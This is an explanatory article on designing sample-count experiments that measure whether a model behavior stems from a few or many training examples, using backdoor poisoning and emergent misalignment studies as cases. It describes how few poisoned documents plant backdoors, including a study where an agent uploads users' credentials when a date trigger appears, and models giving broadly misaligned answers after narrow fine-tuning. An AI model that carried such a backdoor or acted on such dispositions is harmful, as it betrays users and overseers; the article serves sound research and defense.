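# Sample-count experiments: telling whether a model behavior comes from a few training examples or from many

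## What it means for a behavior to come from a few examples or from many

In a sample-count experiment, researchers train a language model several times, each time with a different number of examples that promote some behavior, and measure how strongly the behavior appears. They want to know whether an unwanted behavior comes from a short list of training examples that someone could find and delete. Some results suggest that it can. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes with about 250 documents. But when Rosser and Lee deleted the examples that seemed responsible for several ordinary chatbot habits and retrained, most of the habits remained.

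OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The training data for a later model, GPT-5.5, contained many examples that mentioned the creatures, but OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. That signal favored answers with creature words in 76.2 percent of the datasets the company audited. Answers that earned the reward could then become training examples and strengthen the habit. OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered the data, so the case doesn't show how much filtering the data alone would have reduced the behavior.

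Where to look for the examples behind a behavior depends on how developers trained the model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text (a token) across an enormous corpus. The Allen Institute for AI pretrained its Olmo 3 models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then used a further 100 billion in a "midtraining" stage heavy on math, code and instructions (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). These stages produce a base model, which post-training turns into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Reinforcement learning often follows, with rewards for answers that the model itself generates. Researchers on a budget often fine-tune with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

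The behaviors under study also differ. A backdoor is a behavior trained to appear only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Anthropic, the AI company, gives the example of a phrase that makes a model leak sensitive data. A disposition is a broad tendency that shows across many unrelated prompts, such as giving harmful advice or balancing both sides of every argument. Emergent misalignment is a disposition toward broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers to 20 percent of a selected set of questions, up from 0 percent before. They also made versions that misbehave only when a trigger is present, so the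 behavior a backdoor triggers can itself be a disposition. In all these experiments, a poisoned example is one that an attacker or researcher chose to promote the behavior, and every other example in the mixture is clean.

### Sufficient sets and necessary sets

Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024), in *LMD3*, use the term "data attribution hypothesis" for the belief that specific behaviors trace back to a specific set of training examples. They point out its unstated premise, that this set is small compared with the whole corpus. To test that premise, let b(D) be the strength of a behavior after a given base model trains on the data D, averaged over several runs because training is partly random.

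- A set S is **sufficient**, given other data C, if b(C + S) reaches a stated level that b(C) does not.
- A set S inside a corpus D is **necessary** if deleting it and retraining makes the behavior disappear or fall by a stated amount, that is, if b(D) − b(D − S) is large enough.
- A **small responsible set** is a necessary set that makes up only a small share of the corpus. Both the share and the required fall need stating, since the whole corpus is trivially necessary for anything the model learned from it.

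The definition of necessity follows standard practice in data attribution, which tries to connect model behavior to training data. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) uses as its ground truth the change in a model's loss on a test case after removing a subset of the training data and retraining with the same procedure. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines a similar pair of terms for explaining single outputs. A set of input features is sufficient if fixing only those features keeps the average output close to the original, and necessary if averaging them out brings the output close to its baseline.

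A group of examples can be enough to teach a model a behavior without being necessary for it. Suppose 10,000 examples in a corpus end with the same cheerful sign-off, and any 200 of them would teach a model the habit. Deleting 200 leaves 9,800, so the model still learns it. Leaving fewer than 200 would require deleting at least 9,801. More generally, as long as extra data never undoes the behavior, preventing the behavior requires deleting at least one example from every group in the corpus that is sufficient to teach it. If many such groups exist and do not overlap, no small deletion can do that.

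Sufficiency also depends on what else is in the mixture. In an experiment from *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the rate of German responses fell to 0 percent when the same poison was mixed with general instruction data instead of clean number sequences. If the "other data" are the rest of the corpus, then adding S and deleting S are the same comparison, b(D) against b(D − S), and the two properties are the same. They differ in practice because experimenters usually plant examples in a different mixture from the one where the behavior first arose.

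Suppose a bakery fine-tunes a chatbot on 100,000 customer chats. To test sufficiency, an engineer adds some of those chats to a set of unrelated ones. To test necessity, she deletes chats from the bakery's data.

| | A small necessary set exists | No small necessary set exists |
|---|---|---|
| **A small sufficient set exists** | The chatbot gives out a wrong phone number. The number appears in 20 chats and nowhere else. Those 20 teach it in any mixture, and deleting them gets rid of it. | The chatbot ends every reply with "Happy baking!" So do 40,000 of the chats, and any 200 would teach the habit. Deleting 200 changes nothing. |
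| **No small sufficient set exists** | The chatbot quotes cake prices in Swiss francs. It learned to price cakes from tens of thousands of chats and the exchange rate from 30. Deleting the 30 ends the correct quotes, but adding them to unrelated chats produces none. | The chatbot is patient with rambling customers. Each chat carries only a trace of the trait, and it takes tens of thousands to shift the tone. No few hundred matter either way. |

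The rows are relevant to defending against an attacker, who needs only a small set of examples sufficient to produce the behavior, while the columns are relevant to cleaning up a model. We can infer very little about one problem from a result about the other.

### Four causes that are easy to confuse

The table sorts behaviors by how they respond to adding and deleting data. It does not show why they respond that way, and behaviors with different causes can appear in the same cell.

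The short list assumes that a behavior comes from **a few special examples**, and this does sometimes happen. *Datamodels* (2022) took 300 test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labeled pictures, and estimated for each the smallest set of training images whose removal would make retrained classifiers get it wrong. The estimate was 250 training images or fewer for about half of the test images, and under 40 for a fifth. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, looked for the same kind of set in simple text classifiers and often found a relatively small one. Both works study single predictions by classifiers, which are very different from a disposition in a chatbot. *Under the Influence* (2026) trained small language models and found that interactions across examples played a considerable role, even though it deliberately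 picked phenomena that plausibly depend on specific examples.

When a behavior comes from many interchangeable examples, any modest subset of them produces it, so no particular subset is necessary. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (Bai and Zhi, 2026) works out an idealized version in which training points fall into groups, one point is enough to cover its whole group, and each uncovered group incurs a penalty ρ. If every group has at least two points, deleting any single point changes nothing, because the others still cover its group, so every point in the corpus has a leave-one-out value of exactly zero. An investigator who trusted these scores would conclude that nothing in the corpus is responsible, when the group as a whole is entirely responsible. The Shapley value, which averages a point's contribution over all the orders in which the data could be added, does better,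 but it only splits the credit evenly, giving each point in a group of m a value of ρ/m. Real data are never so neatly redundant, but near-duplicates also push leave-one-out values toward zero.

Sometimes a behavior depends on many different examples together because no single one contains the pattern. In the five tasks of *Connecting the Dots* (2024), models fine-tuned on data that only implied a piece of information could then state it outright. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the evidence in such cases as "dispersed across training data". Copying one example a thousand times would not replace the others. Something similar holds for skills. In *DIVE* (2026), which trains models to use software tools, 12,000 examples spread over several domains led to better results on unfamiliar tasks than 48,000 examples of one kind. *Facts in Stats* (2025) isolates the effect of variety more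 cleanly. Each fact and each sentence template appears about equally often in every condition, and only the range of combinations varies, yet that range affects whether the model generalizes to new pairings. A count of examples can therefore mislead, since shrinking a varied dataset by random sampling may reduce its variety as well as its size, and either could weaken the behavior.

When a behavior is already latent in the base model, the fine-tuning data mostly switch on something that earlier training put there. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest demonstration. The researchers fine-tuned the base model Llama-2-7B on one narrow task at a time, then had a judge compare its answers to general requests with those of a properly instruction-tuned version, where 50 percent would mean equal quality. The untouched base model won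 2.4 percent of the comparisons. It won 22.9 percent after training only on poems, 23.7 percent after math word problems and 16.9 percent after Python snippets. Training on chess games didn't help (2.1 percent). The likely reason the other tasks worked is that the base model already linked requests to answers before fine-tuning. Given an instruction, it ranked the right response above a response to some other instruction 80.4 percent of the time, about as often as the instruction-tuned model did.

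In reinforcement learning, random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are correct, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a math benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for real rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models given random rewards improved little or got worse. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews these results and leaves their cause open. It lists three competing explanations: a quirk of the training algorithm that amplifies the model's existing habits, benchmark questions that leaked into earlier training, and the strength of the model itself. Under all three, the outcome depends on the model's state before this training.

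*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports direct evidence that emergent misalignment draws on something already latent in the model. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf extracted a small set of directions in the model's internal activations associated with a reckless or a cautious speaker. Blocking those directions during fine-tuning cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, and injecting them into the original model produced misalignment without fine-tuning. Nadaf calls the directions necessary and sufficient, but this claim is about directions inside one 14-billion-parameter model and does not establish which training examples, or how many, are necessary or sufficient.

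Latent behaviors are easy to mistake for behaviors that many interchangeable examples teach. In both cases, a small sample is enough to bring the behavior out, and deleting a small sample does not remove it. Rosser and Lee distinguish behaviors that are "taught" during fine-tuning from behaviors that it "elicits". One test is to train on unrelated examples. Without the sign-off chats, the bakery's chatbot should never learn to say "Happy baking!", whereas a latent habit may well appear after training only on Python. Another test is to hold the data fixed and change the starting model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2 on the same responses with the same random rewards, and the outcomes differed, so the examples cannot account for the difference.

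### Planting curves and removal curves

A dose-response curve plots the strength of a behavior against the amount of training data that promotes it. The two ways to draw one measure different things.

To produce a planting curve, the experimenter picks a base model and some clean data, mixes in 10 poisoned examples, then 100, then 1,000, and trains a fresh model each time. The half-effect count, or N50, summarizes the curve as the number of examples at which the behavior reaches half of its maximum increase. The curve measures how many examples of that kind are enough in that mixture and on that base model.

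For a removal curve, the experimenter starts with a corpus that produces the behavior and deletes more and more examples from it. There are too many possible subsets to test them all, so the experimenter usually chooses which examples to delete first by attribution score, an estimate made without retraining of how much one example contributes to the behavior. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) deletes the top-scoring examples for one test case, retrains three times with different random seeds, checks whether the prediction has flipped, and repeats with a larger deletion. With 100 test cases and six deletion sizes, this takes up to 1,800 training runs for each scoring method. Experiments on language models usually add a random-removal baseline, a model retrained after deleting the same number of examples at random, because losing data can weaken a behavior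 regardless of which examples are deleted.

Neither curve alone answers the opening question. A planting curve can show that 100 examples are enough to create a habit, but the model with the unwanted habit may have learned it from 50,000 other examples, or had it before fine-tuning began. The image classifiers in *Datamodels* show that planting and deletion can require different numbers of examples. For half of the test images, mislabeling 35 well-chosen training images was enough to flip the prediction, but flipping half by deletion required removing up to 250 training images per test image. Wrong labels push the model toward the error, while deletion only removes support for the right answer.

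A removal curve addresses the question more directly, but it depends on how well the search chooses which examples to remove. If the behavior survives, there may be no small responsible set, or the scores may have picked the wrong examples. *Datamodels* flipped the predictions on a fifth of its test images by deleting 40 training images per test image, while the best rival method it tested needed more than 600. Someone with only the rival method would have overestimated the number of deletions needed by a factor of at least 15. A successful deletion therefore gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest necessary set, but a failed one rules out only the sets that someone tried.

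Removing examples also requires having the training data, which outsiders lack for most well-known models. Betley and colleagues could fine-tune GPT-4o on insecure code, but nobody outside OpenAI can delete an example from the data originally used to train it. The same is true of open-weight models, whose developers publish the finished weights but keep the training data private. Olmo 3 is fully open. Ettinger and colleagues released the data for every stage along with the code and intermediate checkpoints, so an outsider can take the model as it stood before SFT, remove some examples and run the stage again. Other groups have already rerun these stages. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) followed the Olmo 3 recipe with 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 DPO pairs, and *WildTrace* (2026) ran SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on the published data. Post-training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo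 3 took about 9 days on a large cluster, compared with about 47 for the earlier stages. Rosser and Lee used even less compute for their tests by training a LoRA on a 1 percent sample of the SFT data for the 7-billion-parameter model.

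## How to design a sample-count experiment and fit its curve

Suppose the bakery's engineer wants to draw a planting curve for her chatbot's "Happy baking!" sign-off. Before she trains anything, she has to decide how to score the habit, what to count as a unit of training, which counts to try, how many ordinary chats to mix in, how many times to repeat each run, and what to compare it with. A poor choice in any of these can shift N50 or produce a false threshold.

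### Scoring the behavior

The engineer can measure the probability that the model assigns to the sign-off at the end of a reply. This probability starts to rise long before the sign-off appears in sampled replies, so it shows the early part of the curve, which the share of replies ending with the sign-off misses. If training raises the chance of a sign-off from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the sign-off has become 100 times more likely, but a test of 100 replies will probably contain none either before or after training.

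Souly and colleagues used a continuous score of this kind. Their backdoor made models write gibberish, so they measured perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a text is, with and without the trigger on 300 test prompts. An increase of more than 50 meant visibly degraded text, but they could also track increases below and above that threshold.

Dispositions are harder to score. Researchers usually ask another language model, the judge, to rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values, then report the share of coherent answers that score below 30. In *Position* (2026), Gupta, Nutter and colleagues scored the same answers with different judges and cut-off rules, and got misalignment rates from 3.7 to 12.9 percent. Cut-offs also affect comparisons between models. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), the estimated effect of a training method was a drop of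 1.6 percentage points with a cut-off of 20 and 6.7 points with a cut-off of 40, though the direction stayed the same in at least 96 percent of runs. An experimenter who keeps the raw scores can plot their average alongside the rate at several cut-offs.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, get a finer score by averaging all the ratings the judge could have given, weighted by their probabilities. If the judge gives a 60 percent probability to a score of 20 and 40 percent to a score of 40, the answer gets 28. They still turn these scores into rates with a cut-off of 30, but they also check how much other cut-offs change the models' ranking. Their benchmark scores eight behaviors separately, including deception and sycophancy, because two models with the same overall rate can misbehave in different ways. It also tracks coherence and general capability,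 so that a model that has only become worse at answering isn't mistaken for a malicious one.

The choice of questions can matter as much as the judge. Betley and colleagues reported a 20 percent misalignment rate for GPT-4o on eight questions picked because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance. They built a set of 240 prompts instead.

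A backdoor needs two scores, one with the trigger and one without, because a model that responds to the trigger may also misbehave without it. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a small software agent to upload the user's credentials whenever the system date read 2026. They counted an attack as successful if the agent did so on at least 90 percent of triggered requests. When poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones, 20 of the 27 successful models also uploaded credentials on more than 2 percent of requests without the trigger.

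### Choosing the dose

The horizontal axis of a dose-response curve usually shows a number of examples. Examples differ in length, so tokens are sometimes a fairer unit: the poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens each, far more than a typical bakery chat. Adding examples also adds gradient steps, the small updates to the model's weights that training makes after each batch of examples:

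steps = examples × epochs ÷ batch size

With a batch size of 32, one epoch (one pass through the data) takes 10 steps for 320 sign-off chats and 100 steps for 3,200. If the habit appears only in the second run, the model may have needed more examples or more steps.

*Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (2025) tested how many samples would give a model a conversational tone. Every run lasted five epochs, so 100 samples meant 500 presentations and 1,000 samples meant 5,000. The design therefore cannot separate the benefit of new samples from the benefit of longer training. With suitable settings, 100 samples were enough for more than 90 percent of answers to count as conversational, defined as passing a fixed readability score. This shows that 100 samples are enough when each is shown five times, but not how many are enough when each is shown once.

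Repeating data separates them. The engineer could train three models, each on 11,000 chats in total:

| Run | Different sign-off chats | Times each appears | Sign-off chats seen | Ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 | 100 | 10,900 |
| B | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| C | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

At a batch size of 32, all three runs take 344 steps. If the model trained in run B picks up the habit as strongly as the one in run C, the habit depends on how often the model sees the sign-off, and repeated examples are enough. If B's result stays close to A's, the model needs different examples, so the number of distinct examples is a separate dose. Run A includes ordinary chats because without them it would be a shorter run as well as a weaker dose.

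Experimenters can also match steps after the fact by saving the model at intervals during training. Pallakonda and colleagues trained their poisoned model for 398 steps and its benign counterpart for 200, because the poisoned dataset was about twice as large. By one measure of how far the weights had moved from the base model, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter model had shifted 2.20 times as much as the benign one. When they compared the two at nearly equal steps, 199 and 200, the ratio was still 1.95, so the extra training explained little of the gap. The same method works for comparing behavior instead of weights, but most training recipes lower the learning rate as a run goes on, so a model saved at step 200 of a long run isn't quite the same as one whose training was planned to end there.

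Saved checkpoints can also give a whole curve from one run, with training steps on the horizontal axis. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned models for one epoch on 5,400 examples of insecure code and tested them every few steps. In the runs that became misaligned, the model had on average learned 93 percent of the coding task by the last checkpoint at which it was still statistically indistinguishable from a model trained on secure code. For one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, that checkpoint came at step 8, after about 1,000 examples. This method takes little compute and shows when a behavior appears, but it can't show whether further training on only those 1,000 examples would have been enough to produce it, because every new step also added new examples.

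The way poisoned examples are spread over batches also affects the result. If 160 poisoned examples are placed one per batch, 160 updates contain poison, but at 16 per batch only 10 do. Souly and colleagues found that models needed more poisoned examples when each batch held more of them, and they suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the backdoor. The effect appeared only at high densities, which a realistic attack is unlikely to reach but a small fine-tuning experiment easily can.

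### Laying out the grid

Counts should grow by a constant factor, such as 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800, because nobody knows beforehand whether the number of examples needed is closer to 100 or 10,000. The grid also needs a run with no poisoned examples, to measure the baseline level of the behavior, and at least one or two counts high enough that adding more makes no difference. Pallakonda and colleagues shuffled their examples once and took the first 25, the first 50 and so on, so that each larger set contained the smaller ones. This keeps a smaller set from looking more effective than a larger one just because it drew better examples. But every set then shares any peculiarities of the first 25, so the sweep is worth repeating with a new shuffle.

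If you vary the number of poisoned examples at only one dataset size, you can't tell whether their number or their share of the data matters. In the invented grid below, the engineer mixes sign-off chats into 10,000 ordinary chats and finds that 200 bring the habit to half strength. She then asks what to expect with 100,000 ordinary chats.

| Sign-off chats | 10,000 ordinary chats | 100,000 ordinary chats, if the count matters | 100,000 ordinary chats, if the share matters |
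|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 6% | 0% |
| 200 | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| 800 | 94% | 94% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 99% | 99% | 50% |
| 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Both rules predict the same numbers for 10,000 ordinary chats, so more data in that column can't distinguish between them. With 100,000 ordinary chats, N50 either stays at 200 or rises to 2,000. An attacker would therefore need to plant either the same 200 chats however large the dataset grows, or ten times as many when the dataset is ten times larger.

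Count elasticity puts this on a scale. The term isn't standard, but it works like price elasticity in economics. For two amounts of clean data, C1 and C2,

count elasticity = (log N50 at C2 − log N50 at C1) ÷ (log C2 − log C1)

If the count matters, N50 is 200 both times, so the elasticity is log(200/200) ÷ log(100,000/10,000) = 0. If the share matters, N50 rises from 200 to 2,000, so the elasticity is log(2,000/200) ÷ log(100,000/10,000) = 1. Real behaviors can fall in between. If N50 rose from 200 to 632, the elasticity would be 0.5, and a hundredfold increase in clean data would require ten times as many poisoned examples. A negative elasticity would mean that the clean data strengthen the behavior.

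The amounts of clean data should differ widely. If each N50 could be off by a factor of two in either direction, which is optimistic for a small experiment, the ratio between them could be off by a factor of four. Over a tenfold range of clean data, that error can shift the estimated elasticity by up to 0.6, which makes a constant count hard to distinguish from a constant share. The maximum shift falls to 0.3 over a hundredfold range, but rises to 1.0 over a fourfold range, which makes the estimate nearly useless.

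In their fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. In pretraining, larger models normally train on more data, so a change in N50 could come from either model size or the amount of data. To separate the two, they also trained their two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount of data. With three poison counts and three seeds for every combination of model size and data amount, they trained 72 models in total.

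Pallakonda and colleagues varied benign examples only about fourfold, from 795 to 3,181, but their results are still evidence against the idea that success requires a constant share of poisoned examples. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up nearly half of the data. Yet 22 of the 48 runs with a share of 25 to 35 percent succeeded, because they used larger datasets and so contained more poisoned examples. Pallakonda and colleagues also cite a drop in success to 6 of 17 runs at shares of 35 to 45 percent, but a difference that small could easily be chance. Every run made two passes through its data, so runs on larger datasets also took more training steps, which may explain part of their success.

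### Seeds and controls

Two runs with identical data can produce models that behave differently, because the random seed changes the order of the examples and the starting values of any added weights. At one point of their grid, with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 benign examples, Pallakonda and colleagues trained four models that made the hidden upload on 99.7, 99.6, 88.6 and 23.1 percent of triggered requests. A reader who saw only the mean (78 percent) or the median (94 percent) wouldn't know that one run mostly failed, so it's best to plot every run as its own point.

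Testing each model on more prompts doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how results vary between training seeds. Pallakonda and colleagues used 1,000 triggered prompts per model, which measures each model well but doesn't show how a model trained with another seed would behave. When two out of four seeds succeed, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7 to 93 percent. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code with two seeds each. Two of the models became misaligned both times and three only once, so a single-seed study's classification of those three would have depended on which seed it used.

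Extra seeds are most useful near N50, where outcomes vary most. Running five seeds for every combination of eight sample counts and three amounts of clean data takes 120 runs. Running one seed for every combination, plus four more at the three counts nearest N50 for each amount of clean data, takes 60. Experiments of this size are practical on small models. The 161 runs behind *SilentCall* took at most about 270 hours on a single data-center GPU.

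A control shows how much of the behavior would have appeared anyway. A run without poisoned examples gives the starting level, but you can't tell from it whether any unusual data would have had the same effect. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmless but odd data. Of its coherent answers to unrelated questions, 5.88 percent counted as misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.52 percent after training on toilet-themed answers. If a sweep with bad medical advice levels off at 6 percent, the advice may not be responsible.

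A closer control keeps the prompts and changes the answers. Domingues and colleagues used one for 12 of their 13 fine-tuning datasets, with the same questions answered well instead of badly and the same seed and settings. The engineer's version would be the same 200 chats with the sign-off deleted. She needs one of these controls at every count, since 3,000 extra chats may change the chatbot's style even if none of them ends in "Happy baking!". In a removal experiment, the random-removal baseline serves as the control.

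For a backdoor, the training data should include some of the contrast between requests with and without the trigger. For every harmful request with the trigger and a compliant answer, Souly and colleagues added a harmful request without the trigger and a refusal. This encourages the model to use the trigger, but it also means that each unit on the horizontal axis represents two added examples.

### Fitting a Hill curve

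Once the runs are done, the engineer can read N50 off a plot by eye or fit a curve. The Hill curve, which comes from biochemistry, where it describes how oxygen binds to hemoglobin, suits a behavior that starts low, rises and levels off:

P(n) = P0 + (Pmax − P0) · n^h / (n^h + N50^h)

Here P(n) is the strength of the behavior after training on n poisoned examples.

- **P0** is the strength with no poisoned examples. For a latent behavior it may be well above zero.
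- **Pmax** is the level at which the curve flattens out. It need not be 100 percent.
- **N50** is the half-effect count. At n = N50 the fraction equals ½, whatever the other values are. With P0 at 10 percent and Pmax at 70, the behavior stands at 40 percent there.
- **h** sets the steepness. Going from 10 to 90 percent of the rise takes an increase in n by a factor of 81^(1/h), which is 81 for h = 1, 9 for h = 2 and 3 for h = 4.

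Suppose the engineer's sweep with 10,000 ordinary chats gives these averages:

| Sign-off chats | 0 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 3,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with sign-off, measured | 4% | 9% | 18% | 47% | 66% | 80% | 84% |
| Replies with sign-off, fitted | 4% | 9% | 20% | 44% | 68% | 80% | 84% |

She can do a first fit by hand. The run without sign-off chats suggests P0 = 4, and the flat top suggests Pmax = 84. Rearranging the formula then gives a straight line:

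log[(P − P0) / (Pmax − P)] = h · log n − h · log N50

For 200 chats, the left side is log(43/37) = 0.07. For the five counts from 50 to 800, it is −1.18, −0.67, 0.07, 0.54 and 1.28. Plotted against log n, these values lie close to a line with slope 2.03 that crosses zero at log n = 2.298. So h is about 2 and N50 is about 199, which gives the fitted row of the table.

The straight line exaggerates small errors near the floor and ceiling, where a difference of one percentage point can change the logarithm a lot. For a final estimate, it's better to use software to fit all four values at once to the original percentages. To find out how far off N50 could be, the engineer can randomly draw the same number of training runs from her results, with replacement, refit the curve, and repeat this a thousand times. She should draw whole runs rather than single replies, because the same chance variation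 in training affects all of a model's replies.

If the sweep at 100,000 ordinary chats gave an N50 of 290, the count elasticity would be log(290/199) ÷ log(10) = 0.16, which is much closer to 0 (a constant count) than to 1 (a constant share). The spread of the two N50 values determines whether 0.16 can be distinguished from zero.

If she had stopped at 200 chats, where the rate was 47 percent and still climbing, she would have had to guess Pmax, the level where the curve flattens. Her estimate of N50 would have depended heavily on that guess. A ceiling of 60 percent gives an N50 of 134 and a ceiling of 100 percent gives 231, yet both curves pass within about four points of all her measurements. A sweep that never levels off can only support a lower bound on N50, or the number of examples needed to reach a fixed rate, such as 20 percent.

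### What steepness does and does not show

A yes/no score can produce a large h even when the behavior changes gradually, so a large h isn't enough to show that the behavior appears suddenly at some count. Suppose a judge's average alignment score falls from 80 to 60, 40 and 20 with each doubling of the number of examples, and every answer scores within five points of the average. With a cut-off of 30, the share of misaligned answers is 0, 0, 0 and 100 percent. The curve jumps at the last step, although the average score fell by 20 points each time. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, raise the concern that emergent misalignment may look sudden partly because of coarse scoring.

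Averaging over seeds has the opposite effect. If every run switches abruptly from no sign-offs to constant sign-offs, but one switches at 100 chats, another at 200 and another at 400, the average rises gradually. The fitted h then measures how much the runs differ rather than how quickly any one model changed. A high h also doesn't prove that examples reinforce each other, as oxygen molecules do on hemoglobin, because many processes can produce a curve of the same shape.

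A coarse grid of sample counts also limits what can be learned from a fit. If 100 examples do nothing and 1,000 have the full effect, software will still return an N50 and an h, but almost any N50 between the two counts fits equally well as long as h is large enough. The data therefore show only that N50 is somewhere between 100 and 1,000, however many decimals the software reports. Running 200, 300 and 500 examples would narrow that range.

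Finally, some curves rise and then fall, which a Hill curve can't do whatever its four values. The backdoors in *SilentCall* are a likely case. If the score is the difference between upload rates with and without the trigger, it rises once the model has enough poisoned examples, but collapses when they swamp the benign ones, because the model then makes the upload regardless of the trigger. With only 795 benign examples, the typical successful attack fired on 94 percent of requests without the trigger. Here it makes more sense to fit the two rates separately, or to show the points without a curve.

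### Confounds: answer length, format and training loss

Examples that promote a behavior often differ from the comparison data in other ways, and the model may respond to those differences. Work on emergent misalignment has found three such problems, each of which could make a sample count misleading.

Rao and colleagues found the first in their own results. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Every phase used the same 6,000 questions, each of which had one risky and one safe answer. To track misalignment, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight unrelated questions. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the model then stayed aligned even when training returned to risky advice. If real, this effect would have shown that very little data can repair a model.

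The safe answers, however, were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues rebuilt the safe set so that its answers had about the same number of tokens, most of the apparent rapid realignment disappeared, and the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again. The small count had come largely from the difference in length. Rao and colleagues don't establish why length had this effect, and the corrected experiment doesn't give a number to replace 40. It is easy to compare the lengths of the two sets before training, and the checklist by Gupta and colleagues also covers topic, tone and style.

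Format is harder to control because changing it means rewriting the data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote three datasets in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They turned bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences from ordinary chat into programming tasks, and insecure code into advice about programming. In one example, a reply saying the model liked out-of-tune recorder solos became a function that returned the same sentence. Training on advice or chat caused more misalignment than training on the same content as code, and reformatting the data cut the misalignment rate by 52.5 percent on average.

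A likely reason is that the test questions are ordinary chat. Li and colleagues used the model's internal activations before fine-tuning to measure how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the center of the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the closer a prompt lay to the training data, the more harmful the later answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. An N50 therefore depends on the test prompts as well as the training examples. If the sign-off chats are all about birthday cakes, the engineer will probably find a lower N50 when she tests on cake orders than on complaints about deliveries. Rewriting advice as a function also changes its length and vocabulary, so "format" in the format result covers several differences.

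A model can also learn more from the same number of examples in one run than in another. Training loss, the error that training tries to reduce, is a rough gauge of how much the model has learned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned Qwen and Phi-4 models on several narrow datasets and found that misalignment usually rose roughly logarithmically as the loss fell. They then trained one Qwen model on risky financial advice with many learning-rate schedules, looking for runs that learned the advice equally well but stayed better aligned, and found no convincing ones. On 320 questions about harmful behavior, the correlation between a run's training loss and its alignment score was 0.844.

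Their search also shows how a test with few questions can mislead. They looked for the largest exception to the pattern, a run with lower loss but a better score than some other run. With 24 of the questions, the largest exception was 14 to 16 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the score, and could have been mistaken for a real finding. With all 320 questions, it was about 2 points.

This matters when someone compares N50 across datasets. If 500 examples of bad medical advice cause more misalignment than 500 of insecure code, the advice may be more potent, or the model may simply have learned it more thoroughly at the chosen learning rate. Zhang and colleagues suspect that many claims about which data are worst overlook this. Recording the loss of every run makes it possible to compare datasets at equal loss too. That comparison shouldn't replace the one at equal counts, because adding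 examples works partly by lowering the loss, and fixing the loss would hide that part of the effect. Loss is also hard to compare between datasets because some text is easier to predict. In some of the Phi-4 runs, loss also fell quickly and then barely moved.

Loss can be useless for judging how well a backdoor works. Four *SilentCall* models had final losses within 0.007 of each other, even though their backdoor success rates ranged from 23.1 to 99.7 percent.

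## Counting poisoned documents: the backdoor experiments

Until late 2025, researchers who poisoned language models usually reported the poison as a percentage of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Yiming Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker controlled 0.1 percent of the pretraining corpus, which was enough to plant several kinds of backdoor. They trained models of every size on the same number of tokens, so a fixed percentage was also a fixed number of documents, and the effects of the two couldn't be separated. There was some reason to use percentages, since Carlini and colleagues had estimated in 2023 that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27 percent of one common pretraining corpus. Bowen and colleagues varied model size in *Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) and concluded that larger models are more susceptible.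 But none of the studies of fine-tuning attacks that Souly and colleagues review measured how success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data.

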